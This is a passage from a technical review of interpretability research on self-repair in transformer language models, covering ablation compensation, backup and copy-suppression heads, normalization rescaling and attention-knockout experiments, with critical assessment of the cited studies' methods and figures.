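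Rushing and Nanda describe how iterative inference could lead to self-repair. Suppose an early component writes a signal into the residual stream that a name needs copying, and several later heads can copy names. The first of these heads copies the name and adds a signal that the task is done, so the others do little. If an experimenter removes the first head, the original signal remains in the stream and a later head copies the name instead. No component has to detect the damage, and the later heads may normally do the copying on other text.

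Rushing and Nanda report two observations that fit this account. The backup name movers of GPT-2 small copy names in more general text, and they also began to copy names on the original task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. The second result is suggestive, but the intervention amounts to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, so it has the same drawbacks as other ablations.

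They also added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. In GPT-2 Medium, head 21.1's contribution to the answer then fell in proportion to the amount they added. This would happen if the head's output included a signal that the task was done. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two effects.

If many layers make similar corrections, removing or reordering some of them should also do little harm. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models without retraining them. The models kept between 72 and 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that swapping neighbouring layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium changed the output distribution only slightly, except when the first two layers were swapped. Veit and colleagues had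 similarly found that the error of image classifiers rose smoothly as they shuffled more of the blocks.

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated a range of layers instead of removing any. The experimenters left the model's weights unchanged and blended the results of the repeated passes to keep the residual stream stable. Their findings were consistent with gradual refinement.

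These experiments show that many neighbouring layers do work that is similar or only loosely connected. They do not show that one layer takes over when another is missing, because a model would also tolerate the loss of a layer if each layer contributed only a little. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing and describe only the second as iterative refinement. In that stage, the model builds up features of the task and of the things mentioned in the text.

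There is also evidence against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that later components do not seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads in the name-copying circuit also fit the hypothesis poorly, because they perform one step in a sequence of different operations. Iterative inference may therefore describe simple tasks that many heads can perform, but not basic operations that have dedicated heads or complicated ones that are hard to duplicate.

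*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, lists self-repair among the evidence for iterative inference. Using iterative inference to explain self-repair is therefore circular unless other evidence supports the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains how several heads with the same ability could share the work, but not why training gives them the same ability.

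### Redundant evidence in the training data

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) look for an explanation in the structure of text. Different parts of a document often indicate the same underlying fact. In the earlier prompt about Paul's move, for instance, "Lyon" and "France" both suggest that the language he has to learn is French.

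Their theory treats a text as the product of a hidden global variable, such as its topic, and hidden local variables that govern individual passages. If the passages are independent of one another once the global variable is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

log P(global | text) = log P(global) + e1 + e2 + … + em − log P(text)

Here e1 is the log probability of the first passage under a given value of the global variable, and the other terms are the log probabilities of the other passages under that value. Each passage therefore adds its own evidence. This part of the theory is sound as long as the independence assumption holds.

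Rohweder and colleagues assume that, during training, the gradients for different pieces of evidence are nearly perpendicular, so learning to use one piece hardly changes what the model has learned about another. They argue that separate components will then tend to specialize in separate pieces. Several components would therefore estimate the same global fact from different passages.

Finally, they assume diminishing returns, so an additional estimate of the same fact adds less when others are already present. From this they derive their Hydra effect result, that removing one of the specialized components does not lower the expected score of the correct token.

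Diminishing returns alone reduce the loss from removing a component but do not eliminate it. Suppose two components each supply 1 unit of evidence and the score is the square root of the total. The score is 1.41 with both components and 1 with either one alone, so removing one lowers the score by 0.41, which is less than the 1 it would contribute by itself. For the proof to show no loss, the removed component's average contribution must be about zero once the global fact and the other components' outputs are fixed. It is hard to see why this would be true, because a component that reliably detects French should push the answer towards French on average.

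The theorem also implies no average loss, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the loss remained in the middle layers. Its proof holds the outputs of all the other specialized components fixed, so any compensation has to arise in the nonlinear function that combines them. The theorem therefore does not describe one specialized component increasing its contribution after another disappears.

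The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of small transformers, each with six layers of eight heads, on artificial sequences of 16 segments. In the hierarchical sequences, the last token of each segment depended on both a local state and a global state shared by the whole sequence, so earlier segments helped to predict it. The flat sequences had similar surface statistics but no global state, so earlier segments did not help.

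The researchers zero-ablated single heads and recorded the largest increase this caused in any later layer's support for the correct token. The increase was consistently larger in the models with hierarchical data, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p < 0.001 before correction). When they ablated whole layers, as in the original Hydra experiment, the difference was weaker and was not significant after correction.

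The researchers also tested the theory's assumption that every pair of gradients is nearly perpendicular, but their test was too lenient. They tracked the smallest similarity between any two heads, which can be close to zero even if most pairs are very similar.

In a second comparison, they trained models with 17 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial text. One model learned from a grammar that generates documents made of sections, paragraphs and sentences. Another learned from text in which each token depends only on a short run of preceding tokens. The first model developed stronger compensation between neighbouring layers than OLMo-1B, a natural-language model with a billion parameters, while the second developed none.

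These two comparisons are reasonable evidence that the training data influences how much compensation a model develops, but weaker evidence that hierarchy is the cause, because both also changed whether distant text is useful for prediction. A model that gains nothing from distant text has less use for its attention heads, so removing one may leave little to compensate for. Training on data where distant text is useful, but only one passage contains the relevant evidence, would help separate the two explanations.

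### Supervising every layer

If redundancy is a product of training, a different training objective might reduce it. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, argues that standard training encourages overlap because it judges only the final prediction, so layers can leave work to later ones and build up backup routes. Kerce trained a six-layer model to predict the next token from every layer, using

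loss = final layer's loss + 0.1 × sum over earlier layers of (weight × that layer's loss)

The weights rise from 1/6 for the first layer to 5/6 for the fifth. A control model had the same architecture and training data but was trained only on the final layer's loss. Both models had two unusual features: a copy of each token's original vector that no layer could alter, and a learned gate on each attention head.

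Kerce then zero-ablated pairs of heads in the last layer and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The tasks were preserving a word's capitalization, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and working out what a pronoun refers to when that requires general knowledge (Winograd schemas).

| Task | Test cases | Change with every layer supervised | Change in the control | Ratio |
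|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

This is the basis for the claim that supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger. The highest ratio comes from the Winograd schemas and means very little. Both changes there are slight improvements whose 95 percent confidence intervals include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 percent for the supervised model and −0.12 to 0.23 percent for the control), and the ratio is large mainly because the control's change is so close to zero. Individual results did vary much more in the supervised model, with a standard deviation of 6.32 percent compared with 0.63 percent, so the ablation affected some of its answers considerably.

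The paper bases its capitalization result on eight cases and gives two sets of figures for it. A heat map of the same ablations shows changes of −2.7 and −0.7 percent, which would make the ratio about 4.

The choice of heads is a more basic problem. Kerce removed heads with the same numbers from both models, but heads with the same number need not do the same job in two separately trained networks, and the heat map suggests that they did not. One pair handles capitalization in the supervised model. Removing the same-numbered pair from the control lowered its performance on the gender task by 3.3 percent, more than either ablation lowered the supervised model's performance on that task. So a small effect in the control may mean that Kerce removed the wrong heads, not that other components compensated. The experiment also could not have detected a later attention layer taking over, because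 all these heads were in the last layer, followed only by that layer's MLP and the final normalization.

The study does suggest a test of iterative inference. Supervising every layer on next-token prediction trains each one to improve the current guess, and 26 percent of the supervised model's predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5 percent of the control's. If iterative inference produces self-repair, the supervised model should compensate more than the control, but Kerce expects it to compensate less. Repeating the comparison with heads matched by function, and with ablations early enough for later attention layers to respond, would show which prediction is right.

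## Whether later components take over or only stop opposing

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when the right answer is "Mary", and −3 when it is "John". A later component cancels half of whatever A adds, so the logit difference is 1.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second. Once we ablate A, the later component has nothing to cancel, and the logit difference is 0 in both cases. The ablation changes the logit difference by only 1.5, although A's direct effect was 3. Under the formula for self-repair, the other 1.5 counts as repaired, even though the model's output no longer differs between the two cases.

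Now replace the counterweight with a backup head that adds nothing while A is present and half of A's usual amount when A is gone. When the right answer is "Mary", the two models compare as follows:

| Later component | Logit difference, intact | Logit difference without A | Loss | Measured self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Backup head | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

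The loss and the measured repair are the same in both cases, but information about the answer survives only in the case with the backup head. One way to tell the cases apart is to look at the later component's own contribution after the ablation. A component that only stops opposing can raise its contribution to zero but no higher. If the ablation removed all of A's signal and the component now contributes positively, it must be using information that reached it by another route.

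### Rescaling by the final normalization

Rushing and Nanda derive how much self-repair the final normalization produces when the ablated head is in the last layer of a model whose heads and MLP run in parallel, so that nothing else can respond. Let r be the final residual stream, S the number by which the normalization divides it, and u the vector that converts the result into the answer's logit:

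logit = (r · u) / S

Ablating the head changes its output by Δh. The stream becomes r + Δh and the divisor becomes S′, so

new logit = (r · u) / S′ + (Δh · u) / S′

The first term equals the old logit times S/S′. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor, is ΔDE = (Δh · u) / S, so the second term equals ΔDE times S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

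The first term is the gain from the normalization enlarging everything else in the stream. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the normalization also enlarges. In the earlier example, the logit was 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it and the enlargement was 2 percent, so the terms are +0.2 and −0.51, which add up to the drop of 0.31.

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides shows that the repair equals (S/S′ − 1) times the logit that remains without the head. The repair therefore depends on the size of the remaining logit, whatever the head was doing. A 2 percent increase restores about 0.2 when the remaining logit is near 10, but less than 0.1 on a logit difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the name task. Rescaling also cannot bring back lost information because it only multiplies what is left, so a logit difference of 0 between two names stays at 0.

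Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers of several models. For each head, they used the 2 percent of tokens on which it contributed most. Some values were extreme, so they clipped all values to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. The same average could therefore arise if rescaling more than made up for the head's direct effect on 30 percent of tokens and did nothing on the others. They regard the result as a sign that rescaling has this effect, not as a precise measurement.

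### Neurons that erase less

In the Hydra effect experiment, much of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most, and examined the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron had usually been lowering the answer's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only whole layers would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

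A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in more than 40 percent of cases a single one made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest of 11,008 changes will usually be sizeable. The neurons involved also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in a layer changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out, so the neurons that erase less explain only part of the layer's response. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

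Some of the opposition between layers may have nothing to do with the answer. Patrawala and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers write outputs that oppose each other, which one could interpret as each layer correcting the previous layer's mistakes. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports a test of that interpretation, comparing how strongly a layer damps the previous layer's actual output for a token with how strongly it damps a randomly chosen output from that previous layer. In the six models with the most cancellation, the layer damped the random output 0.95 to 1.01 times as much as the actual one. Most of the damping came from MLP neurons whose gates, which regulate how much signal a neuron passes on, were nominally closed but let a little through. An ablation that removes a layer's output will also stop this kind of damping.

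### Heads that suppress a predicted word

The two negative name movers of GPT-2 small are better understood. *Copy Suppression*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, explains what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

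The head's weights support this account. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. Given a query representing the prediction of a single token, the head attended most to that token for 96 percent of the vocabulary. When the researchers removed everything the head does except these two operations, 77 percent of its effect on the model's output remained.

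Copy suppression explains how opposing earlier components can be useful in the undamaged model. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may exist to limit indiscriminate copying. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether that is why it forms. Either way, the head could respond to an ablation as it does without the model having learned any protection against damage during training.

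On the name task, the suppression depends on the name movers. When the researchers replaced what the name movers send to the two negative heads with the equivalent from an unrelated sentence, these heads attended almost equally to both names. When the researchers removed the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change in direct contribution across all later heads.

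Backup heads supplied much of the rest. Judging by the weights, a name mover that copies "Mary" reduces their attention to "Mary", which explains why they attend to it more once the name movers are removed. They read the name from the sentence, so this part of the repair does preserve information about the answer.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more, so the ablation's net effect on the logit is smaller than 10.7's own contribution.

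Self-repair can also grow with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when a model was fine-tuned on the name task, the self-repair of name mover 9.9 rose roughly linearly until an abrupt change. The paper suggests that fine-tuning created more backup heads. However, its formula for self-repair would give the same result if fine-tuning had strengthened the suppression, so the experiment does not show which happened.

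### A straight line for each later component

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components are already coupled to the ablated one in the intact model. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

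Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, had a very large influence on the verdict. Giving these core neurons the values they take on the twin statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57 percent. The swap inserts the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so swapping every component at once would reverse the verdict completely, a change of 200 percent. The core's share of the total effect is therefore closer to a quarter than to the rough half that Ahmad and colleagues describe, though that is still a lot for one or two neurons.

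The researchers then set the core neurons to a series of doses on the scale introduced earlier, where +1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and −1 is the twin's value. At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later component. This is how far the preference for the right verdict falls when the component takes the value it has on the twin statement at the mirrored dose. They found that a straight line describes the results well:

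E = own + γ × dose

A component's "own" value is its contribution at dose 0, and γ is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. One neuron in Mistral's last layer has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It therefore contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is gone and about zero when the core has the twin's value. Removing the signal halves the neuron's opposition, and this requires no new mechanism.

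Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components whose weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" or "wrong". Of these, 68 had a slope against dose reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16, which reinforce the core's signal. A nonzero slope shows only that a component responds to the dose, so the researchers also tested whether the response was linear. They fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contribution at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65 percent (Mistral) and 91 percent (Llama) of the variance at the new doses.

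A quadratic curve fit the responses better than a straight line, with about a sixth of the weighted squared error. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's error. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1. These results are evidence against components that do nothing until the signal has almost vanished and then switch on, but not against backup heads in general, because a backup head's contribution could also grow gradually as the signal weakens.

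Evidence also suggests that the couplings exist before any ablation. Components whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment predicts a component's ordinary contribution about equally well, so it is not specific to the slope. Versions of the four models without instruction tuning show the same responses, so the couplings must come from pretraining.

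The linear relationship between dose and repair may also explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. The dose from an ordinary ablation varies between inputs, so the amount of repair varies even if the slope is fixed. For example, when name mover 9.6 is mean-ablated, the median dose is near 0, but the dose is above +1 or below −1 on 40 percent of sentences.

### What a negative slope leaves open

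Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads in the known circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads hardly responded. The tenth, 11.10, followed a curve that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7, as one would expect if the two suppressing heads compensate for each other.

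The researchers conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active. But five of the seven heads they count as counterweights are backup name movers, and another, head 10.0, is a name mover that supports the right answer in the intact model. These six count as counterweights only because the definition uses the sign of the slope, and a backup head that contributes more as the name movers weaken also has a negative slope.

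One neuron in Mistral has a value of its own of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. These numbers fit both the description that the core normally masks the neuron's contribution and the description that the neuron is a backup. At dose 0 the core has the same value on the true and the false statement, so the neuron must get the information that distinguishes them from somewhere else.

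Whether a component can take over therefore depends on its own value, not on its slope. If its own value is zero or negative, removing the core's signal can at most end the component's opposition. If it is positive, the component supplies some information of its own. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small seems to have a positive own value, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it lowers the logit difference in the intact model and raises it without the name movers.

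Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that many later components respond in proportion to what an ablation removes, and that some apparent repair occurs because later components stop opposing what was removed. Their evidence does not show that this explains all of the apparent repair. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are uncoupled in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

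### Two estimates of the effect of normalization

Ahmad and colleagues also report that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. This figure measures something different from the earlier estimate of around 30 percent, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

Suppose again that ablating a head worth 0.5 enlarges a logit of about 10 by 2 percent, and that a later neuron's contribution goes from −0.5 to −0.1. Rushing and Nanda would divide the gain across the whole logit, roughly 0.2, by the head's direct effect of 0.5, which gives about 40 percent. Ahmad and colleagues would compare the neuron's actual change with the change that rescaling alone could produce. Rescaling would only move the contribution from −0.5 to −0.51, a change of 0.01 in the opposite direction from the actual change of 0.4.

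Rushing and Nanda removed a head's contribution, which tends to shrink the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, sometimes exaggerated, which can enlarge the stream. Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5 percent figure comes from three example neurons in three models, and they state that the check does not carry over to deletion. Rescaling can therefore matter a great deal for an ordinary ablation even if it explains almost none of the change in a particular neuron.

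### Dividing the repair into parts

Gupta and colleagues take a different approach and divide the total repair among its sources. They damage heads that retrieve a name and then use the equation

H = D − R − B − N

- H (harm) is the fall in the logit difference.
- D (deficit) is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose.
- R (release) is how much less the copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference.
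- B (backup response) is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- N (normalization) is the remaining change, which comes from the new divisor in the final normalization.

The researchers calculate every contribution with the divisor from the intact run, so the effect of the new divisor appears only in N. The equation holds by definition, apart from small numerical errors, and the experiment measures the sizes of its terms.

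In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response supplied 0.51, release supplied 0.32, and normalization must account for the remaining 0.14. The copy-suppression heads subtract only 0.41 in the intact model, so release cannot grow much larger. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as release.

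B is a broad category, so this is weaker evidence against Ahmad and colleagues than it looks. B includes MLP neurons that erase less and any opposing heads that fail the tests for copy suppression. Some of the 0.51 therefore probably comes from components opposing less, but the accounting can't be used to measure how much.

In another experiment on the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed the retrieved name less. The backup heads, which contribute more after a full ablation, barely changed or contributed slightly less. Copy-suppression heads therefore respond to the name itself, while backup heads seem to respond to wider changes caused by the ablation. In GPT-2 small, the weights suggest a more direct link between name movers and backup heads, so backup heads may not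 work the same way in every model.

### How repair changes with model size

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. After a loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered all of it and Pythia-12B only about a quarter. This is partly because the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact Pythia-410M, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the smaller model can regain more when those heads stop opposing.

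A second experiment used 2,000 new sentences and a deficit of about 0.8 logits. Its results, in logits, show that the sources of repair change from model to model:

| Model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Backup response (B) | Normalization (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
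| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired the whole deficit, and the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half of it. The pattern looks more like a single drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. Release, where later components stop opposing the output, was the main source of repair only in the smallest model. In Pythia-1B, one head accounted for at least 90 percent of the attention heads' positive response.

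The researchers also fixed the outputs of selected heads at their values from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the damage. In Pythia-1B, fixing the main backup head still left the logit difference 0.13 above its original value. Fixing the two copy-suppression heads as well left it 0.82 below. The copy-suppression heads must therefore have suppressed much less when the backup head could not respond, although the table shows no release for this model. Presumably the backup head normally keeps supplying the name, so the copy-suppression heads still have something to suppress. R and B therefore depend on each other, and a small R does not show that a model has little opposition to release.

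Larger models still have backup heads. In Pythia-12B, holding 34 of them at their normal outputs raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, even though the net contribution of all responding attention heads had grown by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes cancel out when many heads respond, but they have not tested this.

The researchers also hypothesise that the suppression in later layers corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does. In the two largest models, the preference peaks at the output, so there is less to correct. However, the overshoot disappears when the researchers compare the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name. It may therefore reflect how the models separate two names rather than general overconfidence.

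Reducing the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits gave a similar trend. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B. In OPT, another family of open models, it rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion. All these results come from retrieving a name in template sentences. Size is also unlikely to be the only factor. On factual prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model made up for about 70 percent of the loss from ablating its middle attention layers, far more than Pythia models of similar size did on the name task.

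## Cutting the attention edges that lead to the answer

The ablations described so far removed the output of heads or whole layers, and other components made up for some of the loss. Attention knockout leaves every component in place and cuts only the links between token positions. It can show whether the position that produces the answer depends on reading a certain word directly, but not whether information about that word still arrives through intermediate positions.

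### How the softmax redistributes blocked attention

The softmax converts a head's score s(j) for position j into a weight:

A(j) = exp(s(j)) / sum over all positions k of exp(s(k))

A knockout sets the score of a blocked position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so the position also disappears from the sum in the denominator. If the blocked positions had a total weight of B, every remaining weight grows to

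new A(k) = A(k) / (1 − B)

In the earlier prompt, "Paul moved to Lyon, in France, and once there he had to learn", suppose that a head at the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to "Lyon", 0.3 to "France" and 0.1 to "moved". Suppose also that full attention to either place name would add 2 to the logit of "French", while full attention to "moved" would add nothing. The head then adds 1.8, of which 1.2 comes from "Lyon". Blocking "Lyon" raises the weight of "France" to 0.75 and that of "moved" to 0.25, so the head still adds 1.5, all of it from "France". This compensation happens inside a single head, before any later component runs.

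Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, include this effect in a formula for finding the heads that a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, relies on when it produces a word. Running a separate knockout for every head and word would take too long, so they estimate the loss in the word's score as

loss ≈ [sum over blocked positions j of A(j) × (G(j) − G_mean)] / (1 − B)

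Here G(j) is the rate at which the score rises with attention to position j, and G_mean is the head's attention-weighted average of these rates. In the example, the formula gives 0.6 × (2 − 1.8) / 0.4 = 0.3, which matches the actual loss. Blocking an edge therefore lowers the score only to the extent that G(j) exceeds G_mean, so even blocking the token that receives most of a head's attention can leave the score unchanged.

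Redistribution can also hurt performance directly. If the blocked tokens held 0.9 of the weight, a token with a weight of 0.01 rises to 0.1, and the head writes ten times as much from that token into its output. Part of a drop in performance may come from this unusual mixture rather than from the missing information.

### Blocking the subject and the relation in factual prompts

Geva and colleagues applied attention knockout to factual prompts from Counterfact that the models complete correctly, using 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they separated the subject ("Beats Music") from the words that express the relation. They then cut the attention edges from the last position to one group or the other and measured how far the probability of the answer ("Apple") fell. Each cut covered a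 window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and they moved this window through the network.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

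Most of the subject information comes from the subject's final token. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived when the last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject. When the researchers blocked that token and left another subject token open, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. The final token is the only part of the subject that can attend to the whole name, so it is the natural place for the model to assemble facts about the subject.

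Some of the 60 percent drop has little to do with the subject. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first token of a prompt lowered the answer's probability considerably, whatever that token was. When they repeated the experiment with the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 percent. Blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J had lowered the probability by about 20 percent, but with the first position unblocked it lowered it by less than 5 percent.

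The first position does not seem to supply the answer. When the last position could attend only to the first, no attention layer in GPT-2 XL favoured the answer over all other tokens on any prompt. Redistributed attention is a likely explanation for the effect of blocking the first position. Language models often give the first token a large share of their attention regardless of its content, so blocking it scales up the weights on all other positions. The 40 percent figure is therefore the better estimate of how much these models depend on attending directly to the subject within one window.

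### Why experimenters block several layers at once

Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 XL did not change the answer's probability significantly. Wider windows clearly lowered the probability, and the drop grew with the width.

Knocking out an edge in one layer tests whether the model needs it in that layer, while knocking it out across a window of layers tests whether the model needs it in at least one of them. The results can differ because the last position can read in layer 12 what it was blocked from reading in layer 11. If one successful reading is enough, blocking the edge in any single layer has no effect, but blocking it in all nine removes the information. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small show the same pattern.

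Alternatively, each layer may contribute a little, and nine small losses add up to a large one. As with pairs of heads, an experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the drop from blocking the whole window exceeds the sum of the drops from single-layer knockouts. Geva and colleagues suggest only that the model processes the relation over multiple layers, which fits both explanations.

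Wider windows locate the transfer less precisely. They also prevent the model from combining the parts of the input properly, which Geva and colleagues consider one reason for the larger drops. Even a wider window leaves some routes open. They acknowledge that information may have crossed the same edge in layers before the window, and other positions can still attend to the subject in every layer, regardless of the window's width.

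A window combines the effects of many heads as well as several layers. When Khan and colleagues blocked these edges in four layers of Laya, covering 64 heads, Laya chose options by name about 51 percentage points less often. When they ablated heads one at a time, the largest effect was 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for 29 percent of the summed effects. Anyone who tested only single heads would have missed how heavily the choice depended on these edges.

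Attention weights would not have revealed the important heads either. The amount of attention from the option markers to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of the knockout across layers, but only 0.01 across heads.

The result from Laya also shows that blocked information does not always reach the output by another route. The edges from markers to names reopened after the four blocked layers, and other tokens could have carried the name throughout, but most of the name's influence did not return.

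### Subject information in the words after the subject

More information seems to get through in factual prompts. Geva and colleagues tested whether each attention layer's output at the last position in GPT-2 XL favours the eventual answer over every other token. At least one layer's output did so on 68.2 percent of the prompts, and still did on 30.2 percent with attention to the subject blocked.

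In some of these cases, the model may be guessing from the relation alone. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) analysed 106 short prompts in Pythia-2.8B and identified "relation heads", which read mainly from words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the logits of many sports, whoever the athlete is. The MLP layers at the last position do much the same. Together, the relation heads and MLP layers supplied 54 percent of the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the average token. A model that cannot read the subject can therefore still favour a common answer of the right kind.

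But the words after the subject can also relay information about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues tested this on the heads that read from both the subject and the relation. A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so the researchers could separate what each group of tokens contributes.

On the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" ranked highest of all vocabulary tokens in the part of head 21.23's output that came from the relation words. When the researchers blocked the attention edges from the relation words, except the last one, to the subject, "Italy" dropped 77 places. The head could still attend to the same relation words, but their representations contained less information about the Colosseum.

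Blocking the edges lowered the correct answer's rank in 11 of 18 cases (six heads with three prompts each), left it unchanged in four and raised it in three. The average fall was 167 places, but one fall of 2,860 accounts for nearly all of it, so the counts are more informative than the average. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, "France" still ranked first for head 23.22 after the block, perhaps because France is a common answer to questions about countries.

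In Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 reads only from the relation words, yet it favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked all attention from the relation words to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Cutting the edges from the last position to "Michael Jordan" would therefore not remove this head's information about him, which arrives through the relation words. In the smaller Pythia-2.8B, the relation heads' outputs mostly didn't depend on the subject, so this indirect route may matter more in larger models, although two models are not enough to establish that.

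### A question before or after an image

Prompts that combine an image with a question allow a sharper test, because an experimenter can swap the order of the two without changing their content. A vision-language model converts the image into hundreds of tokens and places them in the same sequence as the text. As in a text-only model, information usually flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

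*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compared placing the question before and after the image in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 36 text layers. The paper's main benchmark, NaturalBench, puts image-question pairs in groups of four and counts a group as correct only if the model answers all four correctly. The model got 35.1 percent of the groups right with the question after the image, and 27.0 percent with the question before it.

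To find out what the answer depends on, the researchers took 250 yes/no pairs, which they chose without regard to the model's answers. They blocked the edges from the answer position to the question, to the image or to a random stretch of text of the same size, in all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy:

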